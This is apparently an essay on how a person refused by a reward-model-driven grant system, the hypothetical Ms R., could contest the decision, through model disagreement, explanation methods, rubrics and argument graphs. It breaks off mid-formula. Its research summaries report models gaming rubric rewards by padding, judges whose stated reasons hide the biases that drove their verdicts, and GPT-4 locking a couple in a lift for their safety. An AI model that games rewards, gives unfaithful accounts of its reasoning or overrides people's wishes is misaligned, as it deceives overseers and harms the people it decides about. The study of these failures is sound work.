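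They also suggest that people in the EU may already have a right to such evidence. The GDPR lets a person give her point of view, which could include new facts, and its right to an explanation could cover queries and disagreement among models. This reading is plausible for new facts, but it is less plausible that an institution must train extra models for each appeal.

### How much reward models disagree

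Reward models for chatbots can disagree even when they are trained on the same data with the same settings. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten models this way. Their scores for the same answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 20. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also found large differences in a closely related experiment, although its ten models shared the same frozen language model and differed only in the small final part that produces the score.

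Much of this spread is harmless, because only the differences between a model's scores have meaning, and one model may score everything higher than another. Banerjee and colleagues removed this effect by looking at the difference between the scores of a better and a worse answer. Averaged over each set of questions, the variance of the scores themselves was between 4 and 6 for both ordinary chat and reasoning questions, but the variance of the difference was 2.37 for chat and only 0.09 for reasoning. So retrained models may agree closely on one kind of question and much less on another.

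For the same reason, the agency can't apply the cut-off of 1.5 to all ten of Ms R.'s models. It could instead set each model's cut-off so that all ten would result in the same number of grants, and then count the models under which she would get one.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied whether disagreement between reward models affects which answer a model picks. For each task and model size they trained 25 reward models, using five random seeds for pretraining, when the network first learns language, and five for the later training on human judgements. Accuracy hardly varied; on a dialogue task, the largest models averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

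That figure probably overstates how often a yes-or-no decision would change, since several of the 16 answers may be almost equally good. None of these experiments measured decisions about people, but they make it plausible that equally accurate models could split 4 to 6 over an applicant near a cut-off.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that models with the same pretraining agreed more than models with different pretraining. An agency that repeated only the final stage of training would therefore tend to find less disagreement, and report a smaller bound on its errors, than one that also repeated the pretraining.

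Models that agree can all be wrong. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, every model in a group gave a high score to a long reply that failed to answer the question. If all ten of the agency's models had refused Ms R., her estimated bound would be zero, yet all ten could be wrong because none had information about her leave.

### What "correct" means when the target is a preference

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that there is one relevant fact about each person, such as whether she will repay. But a reward model predicts which of two files a caseworker would choose, and caseworkers may disagree. So the agency would first have to decide what counts as a correct decision about Ms R.

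It could appeal to the caseworkers' preferences about the files as they stand. The refusal would then be correct if most caseworkers really would choose the borderline file over hers. The original model predicts that 60% would, but it may be wrong. A refusal that reflected a prejudice most caseworkers shared would also count as correct. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise a similar problem with biased data, and leave it to research on fairness.

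This standard also affects Theorem 4, which requires exactly one correct decision. If the caseworkers are evenly divided and the agency has no policy on gaps, granting and refusing might both be acceptable, and then none of the ten models has to be wrong. Ms R. could still object that a random seed settled her case. A lottery among borderline applicants would be just as arbitrary, but the agency would have to acknowledge using it.

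A better standard is what the caseworkers would prefer if they knew about her leave. The agency can check this by adding the leave to her file and asking a panel of caseworkers to choose between her file and the borderline one. If most of them chose Ms R., the agency would have to reverse the refusal by its own standard, even if nobody found out why the model gave her 1.1.

If the panel still preferred the other file, Ms R. could argue that caseworkers' preferences are the wrong test. The fund exists to help people in hardship, and caseworkers' choices are only evidence of who those people are. A model that predicted those choices perfectly could still refuse someone the fund was meant to help. To show that this had happened to her, she would need a definition of hardship, which the comparisons don't contain.

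## Explaining what a reward model prefers

General explanation methods such as LIME suit forms with separate fields for items like income and savings. Most reward models take free text as input, and changing its words one at a time often produces nonsense. Explanation methods designed for reward models therefore usually have a language model rewrite the text in a meaningful way, then measure how the score changes.

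### Rewriting an answer one attribute at a time

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts with a question and two answers, one of which a reward model scores higher. It uses a list of 15 attributes, such as correctness, clarity, verbosity and harmlessness. For each attribute, a language model picks out the relevant words in each answer and rewrites the answer around them, making the higher-scoring answer worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring answer better. An attribute counts as strongly relevant if the rewrite reverses the reward model's preference, and as weakly relevant if it doesn't.

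A person who has been turned down mostly wants to know what would have changed the outcome. In 98% of comparisons between short answers about helpfulness, at least one of the 15 improvements made the losing answer win. The figure was 85% for short answers about harmlessness, but only 39% on a dataset with much longer answers. In the other 61% of those comparisons, the method could list only changes that were not enough to make the losing answer win.

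The method can show that two reward models agree for different reasons. In one example, both preferred a reply that withheld private information about a phone number. One model changed its preference when the reply became less assertive or less relevant, among other things, while the other changed only when the reply became less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice. They also found that disrespectful language towards the user could raise a reply's score.

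However, someone has to list the attributes in advance. If Ms R.'s agency adapted the method to grant files and left employment gaps off the list, her gap would never appear in the explanation.

### Checking an explanation in both directions

For RewardExplainer, He and colleagues train a language model, the explainer, to propose behaviours that the reward model seems to favour, instead of using a fixed list. They test each proposal twice. An editing model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower it.

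One example uses the question "Why can cattle fly?" The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving context. This hypothesis passed both checks. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and moving the direct answer to the end of the stronger response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

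The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then proposes behaviours for 4,000 pairs, and each proposal passes or fails the two checks. Further training makes the explainer more likely to produce proposals like those that passed and less likely to produce ones like those that failed.

He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair, and compared it with contrastive explanations and GPT-4o. The table gives the share of explanations that passed both checks. The ranges in the last column cover explainers built on three language models.

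| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, and the two checks were independent, a worthless explanation would pass both 25% of the time. Contrastive explanations passed no more often than that. But the comparison put them at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o chose three of the 15 attributes for each pair by reading the answers, whereas the original method rewrites the answers along all 15 and tests which rewrites matter.

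Even the best explainer passed both checks less than half the time. But when another language model saw only one of its explanations and the two answers, it correctly identified the reward model's preferred answer 82% to 92% of the time. An explanation can make this possible by describing any visible difference between the answers, even one that didn't affect the score.

Someone who must base an appeal on a single explanation should therefore not accept an untested one. If the agency runs both checks on her own file, she knows whether her explanation passed, so the average success rate matters much less. She also needs to know how many explanations the agency tried, because if it tested three worthless ones, each with a 25% chance of passing, at least one would pass 58% of the time.

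Passing both checks is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a score only has to move in the predicted direction, by any amount, and the preference need not change. In another example, about why waves are "always on land", the proposed behaviour was inviting the user to say which type of wave she meant. Removing the invitation lowered the better answer's score by only 0.31, which counted as a success even though the two answers were 8.78 points apart.

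In that example, the editing model added the invitation to the weaker answer by replacing the irrelevant question about water waves on the moon that had ended it. The score rose by 2.47, but removing the question may account for some of the rise. Language models that graded the edits gave them more than 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should, so such unintended changes may be uncommon. In an appeal, somebody would have to read the edited text to check for them.

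For Ms R., the lower-scoring text would be her file, at 1.1, and the higher-scoring text would be a borderline file at 1.5. Suppose the explainer proposed that the model favours unbroken employment. Removing the employment gap from her file raises its score to 1.2, and adding a six-month gap to the other file lowers its score to 1.4. The explanation passes both checks, so the gap probably did count against her. But she would still be refused at 1.2, and the explanation doesn't account for the other 0.3 of her shortfall.

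### Looking inside the network

Some reward models have parts that are meant to be easier to interpret. A mixture-of-experts reward model contains several small scoring units, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given question. The final score is the weighted sum of the experts' scores.

Earlier work described each expert by the questions on which the router gave it the most weight. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, object that this shows which questions an expert receives but not how it judges the answers. They measure an expert's contribution to a preference instead:

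contribution = router's weight × (expert's score for the chosen answer − its score for the rejected answer).

If an expert has a weight of 0.5 and scores two answers 2 points apart, it contributes 1 point to the difference between their overall scores. For each of 20 experts, a language model is given the ten pairs of answers with the largest contributions and summarizes what they have in common. That summary is used as the expert's description.

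They also removed experts to see whether the model's choices changed. On the pairs where an expert contributed most, that expert agreed with the whole model 97% of the time on one dataset and 93% on another. Removing it reversed the model's choice in only about 1% and 7% of those pairs, respectively, because the other experts usually favoured the same answer.

An expert's output can thus match a decision without being necessary for it. If one expert in the agency's model seemed to deal with work histories and had favoured the borderline file, Ms R. might blame it for her refusal. The agency could reply that the other experts would have led to the same result without it. Because her case is close, one expert is more likely to have been decisive than in a comparison with a wide margin, but only removing it would show whether it was.

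Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for readable features in networks that were not built from separate experts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. One feature might respond to apologies and another to computer code.

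Wang, Mu and colleagues compared their method with two reward models built on sparse autoencoders. They measured how well each description predicted a feature's or expert's behaviour on new examples, with a correlation of 1 being perfect. Descriptions of the autoencoder features scored between 0.06 and 0.23, and descriptions of the experts scored 0.36 and 0.42. Removing a feature from one of the autoencoder models reversed somewhat more choices, 7% and 9%, but that model was less accurate overall. Even the better descriptions fit only loosely, so anyone relying on one in an appeal would have to show that it fitted the person's own case.

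Methods that assign credit to a network's parts can also be wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 models that evaluate answers, nine of them ordinary reward models that return only a score. In 41 of the others, they edited the model's internal activity as it ran and checked whether the verdict changed. A common method's estimates of each component's share of a verdict correlated only weakly, at 0.31, with the effects of these edits.

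Internal activity can still help with an appeal by revealing a likely mistake. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface, 50 models agreed with human judgements only 46% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same models' internal activity reached 85%, which fell to 69% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and similar features. Mukherjee and Sitaram could use the classifier's signal to flag verdicts that were probably wrong. A flag on Ms R.'s refusal would be a reason to review it, but she couldn't base an argument on it. The classifier also needs examples with the right answers marked. It gave no advantage on two tasks where models scored answers one at a time against written criteria, and Ms R.'s agency also scores files one at a time.

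### Reward models that write out reasons

A generative reward model writes an analysis of two answers before it chooses between them. This seems to give Ms R. what she lacks, a stated reason she can dispute. If the model wrote that her six-month gap suggested a weak attachment to work, she could answer with her employer's letter.

The written reasons are often poor even when the verdict is right. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often correct verdicts come with reasons that miss the main point in a reference explanation. In its illustration, a model correctly picks the comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. On one set of human comparisons, a specialised reward model called RRM-32B missed the point in 59% of its correct verdicts. Qwen3-14B, a general model that was almost equally accurate, missed it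 in 40%. GPT-5 with extended reasoning missed it in 11.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest figure, 5.6%, but it had also written the reference explanations and graded the results.

The difference mattered when Lai and colleagues trained a policy with each of the two similarly accurate models. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose.

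Comparing models' reasons with those written by people gives similar results. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke expert reviewers' explanations into separate points and counted how many of them 19 models recovered. The best model recovered about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the reviewers' points. In one case, both models correctly chose the same set of advertisements. The reviewers and o3 cited the other set's failure to meet a length limit and include the product's name, while o3-mini cited the chosen set's good layout and emojis.

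Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why reward models so often give flawed reasons for correct choices. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer to a mathematics problem, but a guess between two options is right half the time. Training that rewards only the correct choice therefore also rewards lucky guesses and the reasons given for them. In their tests, flawed reasons accompanied a correct choice in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a small specialised reward model. The same problem could arise with decisions to grant or refuse, which also have only two outcomes.

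A good reason can differ from the one a reviewer wrote down, so *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checks the argument itself. It checks whether the argument's claims are supported, whether it covers the important issues, and whether it is enough to establish the verdict. The last check assumes that every criterion the argument leaves open is as unfavourable to the verdict as possible. Suppose financial need has a weight of 0.6 and work history 0.4, and each comparison is scored from −1 to 1. An argument shows that the borderline applicant is ahead of Ms R. on need by at least 0.5, but it doesn't mention work history. In the worst case the total is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so the argument does not establish that he should rank above her.

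Ms R. could use a check like this against any written refusal. It would show that the agency's stated reasons were inadequate, but not that those reasons produced the decision.

### Whether the written reasons drive the verdict

One way to test this is to change something irrelevant and check whether the verdict changes and whether the stated reasons mention it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. They labelled the answers with invented details, such as the author's age, ethnicity or education, then swapped the labels within each pair.

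In one version, the labels dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. Swapping the dates on the creative texts caused a 71-percentage-point change in how often Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, chose the first text. Its reasons never mentioned the dates. Google's Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons for the factual explanations. It never mentioned them for the creative texts, although the swap still changed its choices by 31 points.

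An agency that audited such a model by reading its reasons would have missed this bias almost entirely. However, the test used general-purpose models, most of which are now old. The required format also put the choice before the reason, so the test provides little evidence about a reward model that reasons first.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a similar test on 1,000 summaries, labelling each as the work of a language model or of an older program. Some labels were true, some were false, and some were badges that sounded credible but meant nothing. The judging model's verdicts and explanations both shifted towards the labels. The shift was much smaller when the model had to write down evidence on each criterion, with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes.

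Research on reasoning models in general gives mixed results on whether their reasoning affects their answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied how four models decide whether to comply with a request. Once the first fifth of the reasoning was fixed, new continuations nearly always led to the same decision. The paper concludes that the reasoning "largely serves as post-hoc rationalization", although the first fifth could still have affected the decision. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into three models' reasoning and found that the hints changed the outputs, but the models did not acknowledge this. According to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), training a model only to get answers right does not ensure that its reasoning affects those answers, but also rewarding that effect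 can help.

The most direct test of a reward model's written reasons would be to edit them and see whether the verdict changes. Such tests appear to be rare. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) runs a similar test on a reward model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. Replacing those vectors with ones the model had produced under a different scoring criterion shifted its preference, even though the instructions stayed the same. This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the preference, but Ms R. could not have read reasoning in that form.

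Models seem to give more consistent verdicts when they reason first. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models that reasoned before judging gave consistent verdicts in about 91% of bias tests, compared with about 85% for models that did not. An agency could reasonably choose a reasoning model for its consistency and still be unable to rely on its reasons in an appeal.

### Finding a bias and contesting one refusal

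These methods already help developers find biases, because developers can examine many cases and discard the explanations that fail. He et al. ran their explainer on 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both checks and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. They found six suspect preferences, including padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

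They then retrained the model to resist these features. Its accuracy on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations accounted for about 2.5 points of the gain. For Skywork, which started with fewer problems, the explanations added only 0.4 points.

Ms R.'s agency could search for a general penalty on employment gaps in the same way. Suppose it ran an explainer on 500 refused files, 200 of the explanations cited a gap, and 120 of those passed both checks. Even if some had passed by luck and the agency couldn't tell which, it would have good reason to think that its model penalises gaps, and it could ask whether the fund's purpose justifies this.

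The general finding should be enough to get Ms R's refusal reviewed, but the gap might have made little difference in her file. She would need both checks run on that file, with the size of each change and a list of every explanation the agency had tried.

If the agency used a generative reward model, Ms R. could also test the evidence she cares about most, her employer's letter, because the model could read it. The agency could compare her file with the borderline file several times, with and without the letter and in both orders. It should also try a letter of similar length that confirms something irrelevant, since these models can respond to a credible-looking label that means nothing. If only the real letter changed the result, Ms R. would have strong evidence that the missing record was why she was refused the grant, even if the model's written reasons didn't mention her leave.

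## Rewards built from stated criteria

A developer can build the reward from criteria that people can read, instead of explaining a single score afterwards. Suppose Ms R.'s agency retires its old model and scores each file from 0 to 1 on three criteria, with a written weight for each. A grant now requires a total of 0.70, which can't be compared with her earlier 1.1 because the scale is new.

| Criterion | Weight | Ms R.'s score | Weight × score |
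|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Continuity of work | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Documents | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.67 |

Ms R. falls 0.03 short of the cut-off, mainly because the six-month gap gave her a low score for continuity. If the agency accepts that the gap was parental leave and rescores continuity at 0.7, her total rises to 0.82 and she gets the grant. She doesn't have to prove that 0.7 is exactly right, since any continuity score of at least 0.3 would be enough.

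She could also dispute the weight on continuity. If the agency moved 0.05 of weight from continuity to need, her total would be 0.705. Or she could argue that continuity has no place in a hardship fund. If the agency dropped that criterion and scaled the other two weights up to add to 1, her total would be 0.87. These arguments are harder to win in a single appeal, because they would change the totals of applicants who have never been on leave.

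The agency might even reach the right result for the wrong reason. Her employer's letter could raise her documents score to 1.0, which would bring her overall score to 0.71 and get her the grant. But her continuity score would still be 0.2, and the next parent returning from leave might not be able to offset a low continuity score by improving their documents score.

The table accurately shows how the three scores produced the refusal, because the agency calculated the total from them. It does not show where the 0.2 came from. How much of the table an applicant could get and dispute depends on the design of the reward.

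### Separate scores for named attributes

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a reward model called ArmoRM to give each chatbot answer 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. As in other mixture-of-experts models, a router sets the weights, in this case one for each score. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The router can give safety a large weight when a question could lead to a dangerous answer, and a small one when the question is about mathematics. On RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on.

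Only the names of the attributes are written down. The model learns what each name means from rated examples and learns the weights from ordinary comparisons. An agency with such a model could tell Ms R. her continuity score and its weight. But if the router's input included her file as well as the agency's question, that weight could be different for the next applicant, and no rule would explain the difference.

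Developers can also fix the weights in advance, as *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) notes. A fixed weight may still lack a reason if somebody fitted it to past choices. *REMOR* (2025), which trains a model to write peer reviews, fitted its weights to human preferences. Some came out negative, so improving a desirable quality would have lowered the score. The developers thought this made no sense and constrained the weights to be positive. If Ms R.'s agency had set its 0.3 weight for continuity by fitting caseworkers' choices, she could dispute the number, but the agency could defend it only by saying that caseworkers had tended to choose that way.

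The separate scores may also be less independent than they look. In the model that *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) analyses, every attribute score comes from the same internal representation of the answer, so an irrelevant feature can affect several scores at once. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their attribute scores rose with verbosity, and they had to subtract part of the verbosity score from each. If the agency's network gave Ms R. a lower continuity score because of how she wrote, it might also have lowered her scores for need and documents, and an appeal that corrected only continuity would leave those errors in place.

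### Rubrics scored item by item

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each scored separately and then combined. The scorer is usually a general language model, called the grader here. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight. For medical and scientific questions, they had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question. It labelled each one, and the labels set the weights, from 1.0 for "Essential" to 0.3 for "Optional".

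The criteria and the weights are now written down, and only the grader's application of each criterion is still learned. A person could dispute any of the three. However, Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. They describe written weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. An agency that adopted the better-performing version could show Ms R. the criteria, but neither she nor the agency would know how much her continuity score had lowered her overall rating.

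They also found that a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. An agency can still write one rubric specific to hardship and apply it to everyone, because all its applicants are asking for the same grant. Writing a new rubric for each applicant would make equal treatment hard to check.

### Written principles as a training signal

Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, starts from a list of general principles. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it works:

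1. A model answers requests, many of them potentially harmful.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer under a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the answer. They repeat this several times with new principles.
3. Developers train a model on the revised answers.
4. That model writes pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the one in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle.
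5. Developers use these choices to train the model further by reinforcement learning.

The principles are public and anyone can argue about them. In one project, about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on principles for Anthropic's model Claude. But the principles have no weights, and training blends thousands of judgements based on different principles. If Ms R.'s agency trained a reward model this way, the reward model would again give her a single score, but it would have learned from an AI model's choices instead of caseworkers'. She could object that a principle was wrong or missing, but nobody could tell her which principle had lowered her score.

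A model can also apply a principle in ways the people who wrote it did not expect. He, Nadeem and colleagues had GPT-4 control an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

### Accuracy against a single score

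Gunjal and colleagues trained models with different rewards and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Training with a grader's single rating gave a score of 23.9%. Training with a rubric written by a model that had seen a reference answer gave 35.9%. When the model writing the rubric hadn't seen the reference answer, the score was 32.0%, about the same as the 31.7% from a single rating by a grader that could see it. The rubric and the reference answer each improved the score on their own.

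That experiment compared rubrics with a general model's ratings. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared them with reward models trained on preferences. Training with checklists improved a model on all five benchmarks, while training with either of two leading reward models improved some results and worsened others. But the reward models were generally better at picking the preferred answer. On RewardBench's safety questions, they were right at least 90% of the time, while the checklists were right only 71% of the time. This second result matters more for an agency that scores applicants directly, because the agency isn't using the scores to train a model.

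The order reverses on harder cases. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers chosen to be difficult. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Three single-score reward models were right 47% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Graders that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and rubrics written by people raised accuracy by a further 27 points. People wrote these rubrics before seeing any answers, using only the question. An agency also has reason to write its criteria before it reads a case, since a criterion written after reading Ms R.'s file could be an excuse for refusing her.

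### Gaming the criteria

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that models often game a reward because it compresses a complicated goal into one number, and that explicit criteria leave fewer loopholes. Tests of rubric rewards only partly support this. Readable weights are not enough to prevent gaming. Sahoo and Shenk's legal reward had written weights of 1.0 for citations, 0.7 for jargon and 0.3 for length, and their model still padded its answers.

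In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a grader's mistakes in applying the criteria from omissions in the rubric itself. They checked each grader against a panel of three stronger models. During training on medical questions, the share of newly earned credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

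Even the strong grader could not make up for what the rubrics omitted. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. The trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less relevant.

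How the scores are combined also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. Its score on this kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Under a weighted sum, the model could miss the one piece of advice that mattered and make up the points by meeting easy, less important criteria. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered about a third of the loss. Other proposed remedies include hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), and repairing defects in the rubric before training, as in *RubricArmor* (2026).

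An agency that scores files directly faces less of this pressure, although applicants may learn what to write to score well. It still has to choose how to combine the scores, and Ms R. could dispute that choice too. The weighted sum lets her high need make up for most of her low continuity. If the agency instead required at least 0.5 on every criterion, it would refuse her however great her need was.

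### Whether graders apply a rule consistently

A written criterion is fair only if it is applied consistently. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one language model judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71 of them. Another model, which returned a probability that each criterion was met, changed its verdict only when that probability was close to 50%. An applicant with a probability in that range would have good reason to ask for a second review.

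Graders can also differ in strictness. *RubricAtlas* (2026) had two models check 81,469 items in research reports. They agreed on 85.4%, but one marked 56% of the items "yes" and the other 48%. Both ranked the systems that wrote the reports in much the same order, so the difference would matter little in a competition, but it matters a great deal when there is a fixed cut-off. A comparable difference on the agency's scale would be 0.08, more than twice what Ms R. needed.

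High agreement can be misleading when most scores are alike. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), three graders using a scale from 0 to 4 gave identical marks on 65% to 81% of ratings. But their agreement averaged only 0.26 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, partly because many marks were near the top.

General principles produce more disagreement. He, Nadeem and colleagues turned the principles for Claude into 56 rules and asked five models whether chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For two of those, including a rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of cases. These models are no longer current, and a rule about employment gaps would be less vague, so the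 agency should expect fewer disagreements.

Specifying how to read the rules could further reduce disagreements between models. A study by He, Nadeem and colleagues tested 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. These included a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that looks to the rule's purpose. Giving all the models the same method usually made their verdicts more consistent, though some methods worked only for some rules. When no method was specified, the models tended to read rules broadly.

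Ms R.'s case could depend on what "continuity of work" means. On a narrow reading, it might mean months spent working, and she would score 0.2. A reading based on the criterion's purpose might count a lasting attachment to a job, which she kept throughout her leave, and 0.7 would be reasonable. If the agency never chose between these readings, it left the choice to the grader.

### What judges do with general words

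Courts have long had to apply general texts to cases nobody foresaw. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo argues that a model working from written principles must do the same, and that the transparency of Constitutional AI can "only go so deep". Anyone can read the principle that a model should be just, but training determines what the model takes justice to require. A rule about how to interpret the principle helps, but as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out, that rule needs interpreting too.

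Caputo draws one remedy from Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges should read the law in light of the moral principles that best justify it. When those principles conflict, judges need higher-order principles to decide between them. An agency might want both to favour people with steady work and to avoid penalising parents. If it published a ranking that put the second aim above the first, Ms R. could cite that ranking when her broken work record was held against her.

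Another remedy comes from Cass Sunstein, who emphasises reasoning by analogy from decided cases. People can often agree on the result of a case even when they disagree about the reason. The agency could write short cases that differ only in the cause of a six-month gap, such as parental leave, illness, prison or travel, and have caseworkers decide how each should count. One caseworker might excuse parental leave because the parent still has a job, and another because looking after a baby is work. Their shared verdict could still guide the grader, and Ms R. could cite it.

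Applying example cases still takes judgement, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. An applicant who had left her job to nurse her father could say that her employment gap was like parental leave, and the agency could reply that she had no job to return to. They would at least be arguing about a stated difference.

Legislatures leave records of what they meant, and higher courts correct lower courts' readings of the law. He, Nadeem and colleagues find no equivalent of either in how developers train models on principles. If a tribunal ruled that parental leave counts as work, the ruling would not affect the agency's grader until somebody wrote it into the criterion.

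### Does the opacity only move?

A critic could say that the agency has replaced one unexplained number with three. Ms R. knows that she lost the grant on continuity, but a neural network still produced the 0.2, and with 0.3 she would have been paid. The grader could write a reason for the number, but that reason might be as unreliable as any other explanation a model writes for its own output.

A narrower question should be easier to check. In *GrowLoop* (2026), two models using the same rubric agreed with human experts 95% and 96% of the time on whether a reply had a serious safety problem, but only 86% and 82% of the time on its broader quality. In *RubricEval* (2026), three graders of differing ability scored the same answers. The largest gap between their results was 25 points, but it fell to 12 when they judged one criterion at a time and reasoned before deciding.

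Narrow criteria also make errors easier to describe. Mahmoud and colleagues examined cases in which a grader had wrongly given credit and found three common faults: the grader credited an answer that met only part of the criterion, read in something the answer never stated, or accepted a loosely related point. A reviewer with the file and the criterion can look for these faults without studying the network.

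For someone refused a grant, wrongly marking a criterion as unmet is a worse mistake than wrongly marking it as met. The strong grader made this mistake on about 3% of medical criteria, by the panel's standard. At that rate, with ten criteria and independent errors, roughly 28% of applicants would have at least one criterion wrongly marked as unmet. This is a good reason to show applicants the result for every criterion.

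Fixed weights also limit how much a grading mistake on one criterion can change the total. Continuity has a weight of 0.3, so however the grader scored it, Ms R.'s total had to be between 0.61 and 0.91. In a single-score model, a gap in employment could change the score by any amount.

The reply is weaker for broad criteria. "Need" has half the weight, and an applicant who scored 0.5 on it would face much the same problem as Ms R. did with her original score. The agency could split need into rent arrears, dependants and savings, but might then miss unusual combinations of troubles that a learned score could detect.

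Continuity is easier to split. The agency could ask instead whether the applicant had an employer in each of the past twelve months. Ms R.'s letter provides the answer, and a reviewer can check it by telephoning the employer.

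## Decisions computed from arguments and reasons

A rubric can record a better score for Ms R., but it has no place for her objection that the gap should not count against her because she was on parental leave. An argument graph can include that objection. The graph, also called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), is a set of arguments with starting strengths, linked by attack and support, from which a program calculates a decision.

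Leofante and colleagues favour such graphs because, besides explaining its decisions, a contestable system has to take in a person's grounds for objecting, exchange arguments with her about them, and revise the decision if they succeed.

### From arguments to a decision

Suppose the agency replaces its rubric with a graph. All strengths run from 0 to 1, and the agency pays any grant whose final strength is at least 0.5. The grant starts at 0.5, which favours neither side. Ms R.'s low income supports it with a strength of 0.5, and her employment gap attacks it with a strength of 0.6.

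A widely used rule from 2016, called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), turns these numbers into a result. Arguments with nothing for or against them keep their starting strengths. The program then works towards the decision. At each argument it combines the attackers into one number and the supporters into another:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

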